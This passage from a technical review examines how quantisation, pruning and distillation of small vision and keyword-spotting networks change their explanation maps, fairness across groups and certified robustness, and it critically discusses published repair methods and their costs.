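| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The top 20% of pixels in the LIME maps before and after int8 quantization overlapped by 0.80 for DenseNet161, 0.17 for MobileNetV2 and 0.14 for EfficientNet-B0. The last two figures are barely above chance. Unlike DenseNet161, those two networks are built on depthwise separable convolutions, which the MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter and person detector also use.

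Faithfulness changed much less. The next table gives the faithfulness gap for the parent, the int8 version and the 4-bit version, each tested with its own maps.

| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.37 → 0.37 → 0.36 | 0.11 → 0.10 → 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.34 → 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.43 → 0.41 → 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 → 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.09 → 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.31 → 0.33 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.15 → 0.13 |
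| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.16 → 0.18 → 0.14 |

Both results can be true because the deletion and insertion tests evaluate each map only on its own network. Suppose the parent recognises a bicycle mainly by its front wheel and the int8 version mainly by its frame. Their maps hardly overlap, but hiding the wheel lowers the parent's confidence and hiding the frame lowers the int8 version's. Both maps are faithful, and their low similarity correctly shows that rounding changed what the network relies on.

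Another possibility is that LIME never explained some of these networks well. The parent MobileNetV2's LIME maps had a faithfulness gap of only 0.06, so there was little faithfulness to lose. DenseNet161's LIME maps were almost identical before and after rounding, but they missed much of what drove its predictions. Blacking out pixels in LIME's order left the network's average confidence at 0.83, compared with 0.60 in Grad-CAM's order.

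The faithfulness scores would be easier to interpret next to scores for pixels removed in random order. Even a random order could produce a gap above zero, because the deletion test ends with a black picture and the insertion test starts with one that is only blurred.

### How much of the change is LIME's own variation?

A correlation of 0.38 is hard to interpret because LIME uses randomly altered copies of the input, so its explanations can differ between runs on the same model. Rounding would account for most of the difference if two LIME runs on the unchanged MobileNetV2 correlated at 0.95, but for almost none of it if they correlated at about 0.4. Rabbi and colleagues do not report such a repeat, the number of copies or the random seed.

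Their other results provide some indirect evidence. DenseNet161's LIME maps correlated at 0.99 across two versions of the network, so LIME's own variation must have been small for it. The variation could be much larger for MobileNetV2, whose LIME map was barely faithful, as one would expect if the coefficients were mostly noise.

The comparison between 8 and 4 bits is more convincing. ResNet18's LIME correlation with its parent fell from 0.83 at 8 bits to 0.56 at 4 bits. Both figures should contain about the same amount of random variation, so coarser rounding probably caused the fall. At int8, EfficientNet-B0 also ranks lowest and MobileNetV2 second lowest under Grad-CAM, which involves no randomness. Int8 rounding therefore probably changed these two networks more than the others, but the LIME figures may exaggerate the difference.

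The "same predictions" in the title are also uncertain, because Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but publish no accuracy figures. In their example picture of a bicycle, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at int8, close to an even split between two classes. Other EfficientNets have converted badly too, including EfficientNet-B2, which fell to 11% accuracy in Fernandez and colleagues' tests. EfficientNet-B0's explanations may have changed the most simply because compression damaged the network, and its low confidence would be enough to detect that without heat maps.

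Rabbi and colleagues rounded only the weights, using a method that keeps each layer's output close to the original, and left the activations in floating point. An ordinary int8 model on a microcontroller also rounds its activations, and Grad-CAM builds its map directly from them. The maps could therefore change more on a real device.

Rabbi and colleagues cite work on quantisation-aware training by Kerkouri and colleagues (2024), who found that EfficientNet-B0's maps were highly sensitive to quantisation and SqueezeNet's were not. Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, claim that their quantised classifier of endoscopy images produces robust explanations. They support this with example maps from the quantised network, but give no similarity or faithfulness score and no maps from a full-precision version of the network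 for comparison.

### Explanations on flipped predictions

Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at harmful flips, the photographs that the parent classified correctly and the rounded network got wrong. At int8, the average Grad-CAM correlation on these photographs ranged from −0.63 to −0.05 for food and from −0.36 to −0.11 for vehicles, depending on the network. The overlap of the top 20% of pixels was generally below 0.12, about the level expected by chance. They conclude that a flip usually involves a shift to different parts of the picture.

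A simpler explanation is that Grad-CAM normally explains the class that the network chose. If rounding changed the prediction from pizza to steak, the parent's map would show the evidence for pizza and the rounded network's map would show the evidence for steak. In a two-class task, these are likely to be in different places. The parent alone could produce two equally different maps of the same photograph, one for each class. Comparing both networks' maps for "pizza" would show whether rounding had moved the evidence.

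Either way, the parent's explanation of its own correct answer is no help to someone investigating why the device got that photograph wrong.

### Which features survive pruning

Frankle and Bau (2019) went beyond heat maps in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, examining what individual channels of ResNet-50 respond to. They repeatedly deleted a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained the network from an early point in training. They then compared the responses of 2,048 channels near the end of the network with pixel-by-pixel labels of objects, textures and colours in pictures. A channel counted as a concept detector if the area where it responded strongly overlapped the area with a given label by more than 0.05, using the same measure as for the overlap between maps.

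The number of detectors stayed level until about 83% of the weights were gone, then declined along with accuracy. The result was similar in three training runs. However, many individual detectors lost their concept or switched to another. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of those detected the same one as before, so only about 56% of the originals kept their concept. Some of these changes may come from retraining, which would also change an unpruned network.

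In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compressed a VGG16 network trained to recognise objects in the Pascal VOC photographs. They measured whether the highest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the object's outline, scoring only the maps for correct predictions.

| Version | Weights | Mean average precision | Highest point inside the object |
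|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 15.22 million | 91.8% | 80.2% |
| Individual weights pruned | 0.53 million | 87.4% | 75.4% |
| Channels pruned | 3.27 million | 83.8% | 75.3% |
| Distilled student | 0.29 million | 76.9% | 67.3% |

Maps from three other explanation methods also got worse, so the result doesn't depend on Grad-CAM. Performance fell in every row of Park and colleagues' table, although they argue that compression can ruin explanations even when performance stays the same. The student was also at a disadvantage because it started from random weights, while its teacher started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

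A map that highlights areas outside the object can also be faithful. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, its map should highlight the water.

The student is the closest of these networks to microcontroller size. At one byte per weight it would take about 290 kB, which would fit in typical flash memory, though Park and colleagues tested only pruning and distillation. They also tried to preserve its explanations by adding a term to the training loss:

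total loss = usual loss + β × distance between the student's and teacher's maps

where β sets how much the maps matter. With the best-performing version of this term, the highest point fell inside the object 79.1% of the time instead of 67.3%, and mean average precision rose to 80.9%. Training a network to produce a certain kind of map could improve the map without changing the features behind it. But the other three explanation methods, which were not part of the training, also gave better maps, so the features probably did change.

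### What people make of the maps

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) used VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights, trained on ten classes of photograph. They deleted between 50% and 97% of the weights in its convolutional layers, then collected 37,500 judgements of its Grad-CAM maps from paid online workers.

In one experiment, workers saw two maps of the same photograph and rated which was more reasonable on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Merkle and colleagues report that workers preferred the pruned networks' maps, but this is very weak evidence of any preference. The largest average preference was 0.03 points, and agreement between workers was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

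Another experiment had right and wrong answers. Merkle and colleagues hid the least important 90% of each picture and asked workers what it showed.

| Weights removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8% |
| 50% | 86.4% |
| 75% | 82.1% |
| 87.5% | 81.2% |
| 97% | 81.3% |

The improvement at 50% sparsity is only 14 more correct answers out of 2,500, so it could easily be chance. The fall of four to five points at higher sparsity is more convincing. The change in accuracy varied greatly by class. At 75% sparsity, correct answers for parachutes fell from 88% to 71%, while those for dogs rose from 90% to 96%.

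These results show how recognisable the highlighted area is, which is different from how faithfully the map reflects the network's reasoning. For one photograph of a chainsaw, the unpruned network's map highlighted a person's pose and a tree, and only one of five workers recognised the chainsaw. The map may still have been faithful if the network had learned to associate chainsaws with trees. A map confined to the chainsaw would have scored better with the workers but hidden any such weakness.

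### Does pruning make explanations less faithful?

Newer studies suggest that moderate pruning does not. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18 to between 10% and 70% sparsity. Accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the unpruned network's. They removed the pixels that each saliency map ranked highest and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

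The result depended on the explanation method. Maps made from plain pixel gradients were most faithful at about 20% sparsity. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, improved only above 30% sparsity and did best at 50% to 70%. A faster fall in accuracy when pixels are removed may also mean that the pruned network is more sensitive to missing pixels in general. Measuring the fall after removing random pixels would test this.

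Suwal and colleagues also extracted the visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes. From 30% sparsity onwards, these patterns increasingly mixed parachute fabric with water and unrelated textures. The team judged this by eye for a single class, so it is only weak evidence that clearer heat maps can come with less coherent features. They also cite Tan (2024), who found that pruning without retraining can ruin explanations while predictions stay stable.

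The kind of pruning may matter more than the amount. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested Grad-CAM on networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling every pixel in a street scene and estimating its distance. When they deleted individual weights, the explanations stayed faithful up to 90% sparsity. When they deleted whole channels, which is how a microcontroller engineer would prune, faithfulness generally held at lower levels of pruning but could fall quickly at higher levels.

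Demetriou and colleagues used a different network for each pruning method, so the networks may account for part of the difference. They also point out that faithfulness fell sharply only in networks whose performance also fell sharply, which an engineer would reject anyway.

### Computing the explanation on the chip

A device can compute its own explanations, or send its inputs to a larger computer that explains them using the parent network. The first option explains the network that the device runs, but the computation has to fit in the memory and time available.

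| Method | Runs of the network | Extra working memory | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 | One layer's activations, about 28 kB for MobileNetV3-Small | Works only with a certain kind of final layer |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a partial backward pass | The same activations, plus gradients | Ordinary microcontroller software calculates no gradients |
| LIME | Often about 1,000 | About 10 kB for 50 patches, plus a copy of the input | Time and energy |

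CAM, an older method than Grad-CAM, uses the weights of the network's final layer instead of gradients. Dehghani and colleagues estimated its memory use for MobileNetV3-Small on an assumed Cortex-M7 chip with 512 kB of working memory. They reserved 128 kB for the system and 200 kB for the network, which left 184 kB for explanations. They estimated that CAM needs 27.6 kB, which matches the size of the last convolutional layer's output (7 × 7 cells × 576 channels) at one byte per value.

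They classify Grad-CAM as unsuitable for running on the chip, but many small networks don't need its gradients. If a network averages each channel over the grid and passes the averages straight to its final layer, the score is

y = sum over channels of v_k × average of A_k (plus a constant)

where v_k is a weight in the final layer. The gradient for channel k is then v_k divided by the number of cells, and it is the same in every cell. Grad-CAM therefore gives the same map as CAM, apart from its scale and the removal of negative values, and the chip already stores every v_k.

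The MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter ends this way. Its last convolutional layer has 25 × 5 cells and 64 channels, so computing a map for one word takes 8,000 bytes of activations and about 8,000 multiplications. The engineer has to make that layer's output a second output of the network, because the software would otherwise reuse the memory that holds it.

Other designs need a real backward pass. *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers* (2026) shows that a microcontroller can run one for training, using a Cortex-M4 chip with 256 kB of working memory and an external memory chip. It also notes that gradients add computation and memory writes. Grad-CAM needs less than training because its backward pass only has to reach the last convolutional layer.

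LIME is too slow for most devices. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) measured 47.1 milliseconds per prediction for a small ResNet on a microcontroller's ordinary processor and 5.1 milliseconds on its neural accelerator. LIME's image software runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of the image by default, so one explanation would take 47 seconds on the processor or 5 seconds on the accelerator. MobileNetV2 took 320 milliseconds per prediction on the ordinary processor, so an explanation would take more than five minutes. Using fewer copies saves time but makes the map vary more from run to run.

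These resource requirements are estimates. Few published studies have measured explanations running on a real microcontroller. Dehghani and colleagues cite three systems that generate explanations on edge devices, a category that also includes much larger computers. They say that such studies often provide little analysis of the resources used. Their own timings do not come from a microcontroller either.

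### Explaining the parent instead

Running the explanation method on the parent avoids these limits, but the resulting explanation can describe features that the device's network doesn't use. Rabbi and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is small for DenseNet161 and considerable for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. An engineer can check for the problem before release by ranking pixels with the parent's map, deleting them in that order and measuring the int8 network's confidence. If confidence falls as quickly as it does with the int8 network's own map, the parent's explanations are good enough for that task.

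A safer choice is to run the int8 network itself on the larger computer. LIME needs only the network's outputs, so it works unchanged. For Grad-CAM, the engineer can convert the stored integers back to floating-point numbers, as Costa and Pinto did to compare gradients. The device still has to send or store the input, and a colour picture of 96×96 pixels takes about 28 kB. Copying pictures to another computer may also be unacceptable for a doorbell advertised as keeping them on the device.

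## Repair experiments: distillation and training methods that aim to keep more than accuracy

A small network may perform poorly for a group because it has too few weights to learn that group's cases, or because its training didn't reward learning them. Repair experiments help separate these causes. Researchers change the training but keep the network the same size, and if the harm shrinks, size alone did not cause it. A failed repair proves less, since another training method might still work. A successful repair can also mislead if the repaired network got more training than the network it is compared with.

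None of the networks in this section ran on a microcontroller. Two of them, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, would fit in 1 MB of flash after int8 conversion, but most of the others would not.

### What a student copies

Distillation needs the teacher's answers as probabilities. If z is the score the network gives each class, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T))

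where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives a recording scores of 5 for "go", 3 for "no" and 1 for "dog". At T = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising T to 4 flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%. At T = 40 they are 35%, 33% and 32%, and the student learns almost nothing.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, give the full training loss, which in simplified notation is

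L = α × T² × D(student, teacher) + (1 − α) × (student's error on the true labels)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of softened probabilities. The factor T² offsets the smaller gradients caused by dividing the scores by T. Here α is the teacher's share of the loss, as in the studies below, whereas Lê and colleagues used α for the labels' share.

### Temperature and fairness

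Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained five teachers, five ordinary students and five distilled students at each temperature from 2 to 10. They counted the classes with significant changes, much as Hooker and colleagues did for pruning. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, where about 50 of the 1,000 classes would again show a significant change by chance. The ordinary student's accuracy was 68.6%.

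| Temperature | Student's accuracy | Classes that differ from the ordinary student | Classes that differ from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.9% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 408 | 86 |

As the distillation temperature (T) rises, the student's strengths and weaknesses become more like the teacher's, though the effect is weaker in the much smaller ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, the distilled student performed differently from the ordinary student on 5 of the 100 classes at T = 2, the number expected by chance, and on 22 at T = 10.

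Distillation can make a student fairer if its teacher is fairer. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained ResNet-18 students to detect smiles in CelebA and compared their results for younger and older people. They measured the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between the two groups in the share of smiles detected and the share of non-smiling faces labelled as smiling. It was 6.1 points for a student trained without distillation, 5.0 for a student distilled at T = 10 and 4.7 for the teacher. The students all had the same architecture, so size alone does not explain the undistilled student's larger gap.

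DistilBERT, a language model far too large for a microcontroller, showed the same pattern when trained to recognise toxic posts. The gap between posts that mention race and posts that don't fell from 6.4 points to 3.0 at T = 9. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also found that higher temperatures made outputs more consistent across similar inputs. But at temperatures of 20 to 40, fairness and accuracy both got worse.

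Their claim that a student can become fairer than its teacher is less secure because it rests partly on demographic parity, the gap in how often the network gives each group a positive answer. In a test with synthetic coloured shapes, the teacher classified every picture correctly and still had a parity gap of 3.6 points. The student's gap was smaller, at 3.1 points, but only because it misclassified 7% of the pictures. On CelebA, the student distilled at T = 10 also had a smaller parity gap between age groups than the teacher, but it did no better on equalised odds.

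### When the teacher is wrong

Copying the teacher harms the student where the teacher is unreliable. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy rose by 0.15 points, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 3.6 points. Distilling a ResNet-34 into another ResNet-34 raised average accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes by 2.6, so the harm doesn't require a smaller student.

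Accuracy can also fall for some groups of people in the same way. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but it fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

They attribute the harm to the teacher's confident errors. In a version of CIFAR-100 with some very rare classes, they sorted the classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave a wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student generally did even worse on those sets. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that common remedies, such as raising the temperature, soften the teacher's errors but still train the student to imitate them.

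Lukasik and colleagues' repair gives each class c its own α:

α_c = max(0, average of (teacher's probability for c − its mean probability for the other classes))

The average is over held-out examples of class c, because the teacher may have memorised the training examples. In a ten-class task, if the teacher gives the right class a probability of 70% on average, α is 0.67. If it gives the right class only 20%, α is 0.11, and the student learns almost entirely from the labels. In the table, each student has the same architecture as its teacher. The first figure in each cell is average accuracy and the second is accuracy on the ten worst classes.

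| Task and network | Ordinary training | Ordinary distillation | Distillation with per-class α |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.3% / 52.1% | 75.2% / 54.7% | 75.4% / 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes, ResNet-56 | 43.2% / 2.3% | 45.4% / 0.9% | 48.6% / 4.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.4% / 23.6% | 76.4% / 22.0% | 76.6% / 23.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the repair beat ordinary training on both measures at the same network size. On ImageNet, it only undid most of the harm that distillation had caused. When some classes were rare, it nearly doubled accuracy on the ten worst classes, but only to 4.2%, which is still too low to be useful.

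Lukasik and colleagues also shuffled the α values randomly among the CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 56.6% to 53.1%, which is good evidence that the repair works by relying on the teacher only where the teacher is accurate.

*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) changes the loss to put more emphasis on the worst class. Some of its students balanced average and worst-class accuracy better than their larger ResNet-56 teachers.

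### Distilling resistance to attack

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a student also inherits its teacher's resistance to adversarial examples. Their method, adversarially robust distillation, shows the student an attacked picture and trains it to give the answer the teacher gives for the original:

L = α × T² × D(student on attacked picture, teacher on original) + (1 − α) × (student's error on original)

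The student in the table is MobileNetV2, with about 2.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is 20-step PGD, which can change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Teachers labelled "robust" had adversarial training.

| Student's training | Teacher | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary distillation | Robust ResNet-18 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
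| Adversarial training | None | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust distillation | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust distillation | Robust ResNet-18 | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust distillation | Robust Wide ResNet | 82.6% | 50.4% |

Most of the student's robustness comes from training on attacked pictures. Robust distillation reaches 44.6% accuracy under attack even with an ordinary, non-robust teacher, and replacing that teacher with a robust ResNet-18 adds less than six points. Compared with adversarial training alone, the best student gains 3.5 points under attack and 2.1 on ordinary pictures, with no change in the network's size.

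The second row is more surprising, because that student never saw an attacked picture and still kept 38.2% accuracy. But this inherited robustness is fragile. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.95, giving the true labels a 5% share of the loss, accuracy under attack fell to 9.7%. With an adversarially trained Wide ResNet as the teacher, it was only 5.5%. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also finds that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes training the student to match both the teacher's answers and its gradients with respect to the input.

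Distilling from a more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several teachers into a ResNet-18 with an existing method. A teacher with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced one with 52.2%.

Lee and Chung argue that a very robust teacher remains confident on pictures that fool the student, so its answers carry little more information than the plain labels and the student overfits. Their method gives more weight to training pictures on which the attack also makes the teacher less certain. With the 73.7% teacher, a MobileNetV2 trained this way reached 49.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 41.2% for Goldblum and colleagues' method and 46.5% for the better of two kinds of adversarial training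 without a teacher. With a more suitable teacher and a ResNet-18 student, its lead over the best older method shrank to 0.1 points.

A student copies its teacher most reliably on the kinds of input used in distillation. When Goldblum and colleagues flipped and cropped the training images during ordinary distillation, accuracy under attack rose from 32.1% to 38.2%. Yahyati and colleagues apply this idea to counterfactual explanations by checking the quantised network on both real records and the altered inputs that reversed the parent network's decision. They suggest that the same approach could work with pruning and distillation.

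Engineers can also make an already compressed network more robust without a teacher network. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) continued training pruned and quantised networks on adversarial inputs. The networks became about as robust as adversarially trained networks, with less computation.

### Pruning with a score for each group

Ordinary pruning keeps the weights that matter most on average, so it can delete ones that matter mainly to a small group. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, score each weight separately for each group:

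importance of weight w to group k = (g × w)²

where g is the gradient of that group's loss with respect to w. The product g × w estimates how much the group's loss would change if pruning set w to zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 for group B and 0.1 for group A scores 0.01 for B and 0.0004 for A, so deleting it would mainly affect B.

FairGRAPE prunes the network layer by layer. It adds up the scores to find each group's share of a layer's total importance, then chooses which weights to keep, one at a time. At each step, it finds the group whose share has fallen furthest below its original level and keeps the remaining weight with the highest score for that group. Once it has kept enough weights, it deletes the rest. After pruning every layer, it trains the network for five passes through the data, then begins the next round.

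In the table, a MobileNetV2 predicts the gender label of faces in UTKFace after losing 90% of its weights.

| Pruning method | All | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 5.5 points |
| Smallest weights removed | 81.9% | 82.1% | 84.9% | 77.2% | 82.4% | 7.7 |
| SNIP | 91.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 7.0 |
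| FairGRAPE | 91.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 6.1 |

FairGRAPE added 0.6 points to the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and SNIP added 1.5. The two methods differed much more when the network had to predict the ethnicity label itself. Accuracy on Indian faces was 83.3% without pruning, 79.0% with FairGRAPE, 70.1% with SNIP and 41.4% after removing the smallest weights. In that task, though, the groups are also the classes, as in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

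It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the group scores. Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA by comparing FairGRAPE with a version they describe as having the same 22 rounds of retraining but no group scores. That version's accuracy for men, for women and overall is identical to the published figures for lottery ticket pruning, a rival method that ranks weights by size. The version therefore seems to be lottery ticket pruning, which would mean that the comparison also changes how weights are ranked. Repeated retraining clearly helps, since FairGRAPE's accuracy was 90.9% with 22 rounds and 89.3% with one. This also affects comparisons with SNIP, which prunes only once.

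FairGRAPE needs group labels, but not for every picture. On CelebA it worked best when it calculated the scores from 20% of the training images. Lin and colleagues also tried it without labels, using software to sort the faces into seven clusters of similar pictures. They tested this on a ResNet-34 that predicted ethnicity on FairFace, a more balanced collection of faces, with 99% of the network's weights removed. The standard deviation of the groups' accuracy losses was 7.4 points with clusters, 6.1 with real labels and 10.7 with SNIP, so clustering kept most of FairGRAPE's advantage over SNIP.

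A simpler approach, in which Lin and colleagues had SNIP choose weights using only non-white faces, made the groups' losses slightly more uneven. Another obstacle is that FairGRAPE deletes individual weights, which seldom makes a network faster on a microcontroller.

### Certificates that survive compression

Attack tests can show that a network is fragile but can't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input within a given limit can alter the network's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured in attack tests.

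One way to get a certificate is to follow ranges of values through the network. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Software repeats this layer by layer, and the prediction is safe if the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The calculated ranges are often wider than the range of values the network can actually produce, so a network may be robust without having a certificate.

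*Compression Aware Certified Training*, by Xu and Singh (2025), introduces CACTUS, which trains one network to keep its certificates under compression. For each batch of training images, it adds the loss of the full network to that of a copy pruned to a randomly chosen sparsity. Each loss combines ordinary error with an estimate of the worst error an allowed change could cause.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS trains against the most harmful small change to the weights instead. If each weight is allowed to change by at least half a rounding step, the allowed changes include any that rounding the weights could cause. In practice, the software only approximates the most harmful change, and the argument doesn't apply to rounding activations.

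The table compares CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not account for compression, on CIFAR-10. Attackers may change each colour value by up to 2 or 8 levels out of 255. The first figure in each cell is ordinary accuracy and the second is certified accuracy. Xu and Singh trained separate CACTUS networks for pruning and for quantisation, so the table has two uncompressed rows.

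| Compression | SABR, 2 levels | CACTUS, 2 levels | SABR, 8 levels | CACTUS, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained for pruning) | 79.2% / 62.8% | 78.3% / 61.9% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.0% / 34.8% |
| 50% pruned, whole filters | 76.3% / 56.9% | 78.0% / 62.6% | 51.3% / 33.6% | 51.9% / 34.3% |
| 70% pruned, whole filters | 71.6% / 54.9% | 76.4% / 61.6% | 46.2% / 22.4% | 50.8% / 30.4% |
| 50% pruned, single weights | 78.1% / 58.1% | 79.1% / 63.2% | 51.7% / 34.5% | 52.2% / 34.7% |
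| 70% pruned, single weights | 73.3% / 57.3% | 79.3% / 64.7% | 50.0% / 31.7% | 51.9% / 32.5% |
| None (trained for quantisation) | 79.2% / 62.8% | 75.8% / 60.7% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 51.3% / 32.7% |
| 16-bit floating point | 67.2% / 31.3% | 74.7% / 58.3% | 45.4% / 12.1% | 48.2% / 31.9% |
| Int8 | 68.3% / 17.9% | 71.2% / 58.3% | 42.2% / 1.1% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

The pruning results are plausible. CACTUS loses less than a percentage point when uncompressed. After 70% pruning by whole filters, its certified accuracy at the 8-level limit is 30.4%, compared with 22.4% for SABR. At 90% sparsity, certified accuracy at that limit fell to 22.3% for CACTUS and 18.7% for SABR.

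The quantisation results are harder to believe. SABR lost 12 points of ordinary accuracy at the 2-level limit just from storing numbers in 16 bits, while Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost only 0.03 points from the same step. Something other than rounding may have gone wrong in the conversion. On a ResNet-18 at the same limit, SABR and CACTUS kept 41.2% and 44.8% certified accuracy at int8, so the fall from 62.8% to 17.9% probably exaggerates the need for the repair. Some of Xu and Singh's other figures are also inconsistent. One comparison lists SABR's results for 50% and 70% pruning as those for no pruning and 50% pruning.

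The network in the table has about 17 million weights, judging by its published layer sizes, so even at int8 it would need about 17 MB of flash. These experiments don't show whether a 50 KB network can get useful certificates.

### What the repairs cost

| Repair and test network | Extra training | Group labels | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation at T = 10 (ResNet-18, CelebA) | A teacher | Only to check the result | +0.5 points against an ordinary student |
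| Per-class α (ResNet-56, CIFAR-100) | A teacher, plus another to estimate its accuracy on each class | None | +2.1 against ordinary training |
| Robust distillation (MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10) | 41 hours instead of 5, plus a robust teacher | None | −10.9 against ordinary distillation |
| FairGRAPE (MobileNetV2, CelebA, 90% sparsity) | 22 rounds of pruning and retraining | For a sample, or clusters | −0.9 against the unpruned network |
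| CACTUS for pruning (17 million weights, CIFAR-10, 8 levels) | 416 minutes instead of 296 | None | −0.4 against SABR, both uncompressed |

Longer training is the easiest drawback to accept, since the maker trains the network only once and a microcontroller network trains much faster than these. Goldblum and colleagues also have a faster version of robust distillation, which takes about five hours, but the resulting network is only 37% accurate under attack. Lost accuracy matters more, because a product that misses its accuracy target won't ship, however robust it is.

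Unlike the Recti-Q adapter, these methods add no layers, so the chip needs no extra memory for the repair itself, though FairGRAPE's network still has to store the positions of its remaining weights. For a fairness problem in a yes-or-no task, adjusting the decision threshold takes less work than any of these methods and is worth trying first.

### Can one repair undo another?

Improving robustness can introduce a new kind of unfairness. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) reports that adversarial training and robust distillation both protect easy classes well and hard classes poorly. Its method gives each class its own temperature and outperforms earlier methods on a score that combines robustness with evenness across classes, although such a score can rise even if one of its parts gets worse. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training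 via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) develops the same method further.

*FERD* (2025) examines robust student networks trained on synthetic pictures, a method for cases where the original data is unavailable. The students were more robust on some classes than others even when each class had the same number of pictures, so *FERD* generates more pictures of the less robust classes.

Lee and Chung measured the accuracy of the same ResNet-18 students, all distilled from one teacher, on ordinary data, on shifted data that included noise and blur, and under attack.

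| Method | Ordinary | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues' robust distillation | 84.4% | 73.9% | 40.8% | 25.9% |
| Best earlier method under attack (IGDM) | 85.7% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 30.4% |
| Lee and Chung's method | 83.7% | 74.5% | 50.4% | 35.4% |
| The same, with extra training on original pictures | 86.4% | 76.3% | 49.7% | 34.5% |

IGDM had higher ordinary accuracy and resisted attacks better than Goldblum and colleagues' method, but it scored 2.7 points lower on shifted data. Tests on only ordinary and attacked pictures would have missed that loss. The method in the last row beats both older methods in every column, so these properties don't always have to be traded against each other. The comparison doesn't include a student trained without robustness methods, so it can't show how much robust training itself lowers accuracy on shifted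 data.

Training a network to withstand one kind of compression doesn't fully protect it against another. At the 8-level limit, Xu and Singh's network trained for pruning had 34.8% certified accuracy uncompressed but 21.6% after int8 conversion. Training for both raised the int8 figure to 27.5%, slightly below the 28.8% of a network trained for quantisation alone. They tested pruning and int8 separately, so it isn't known how robust these networks are after both.

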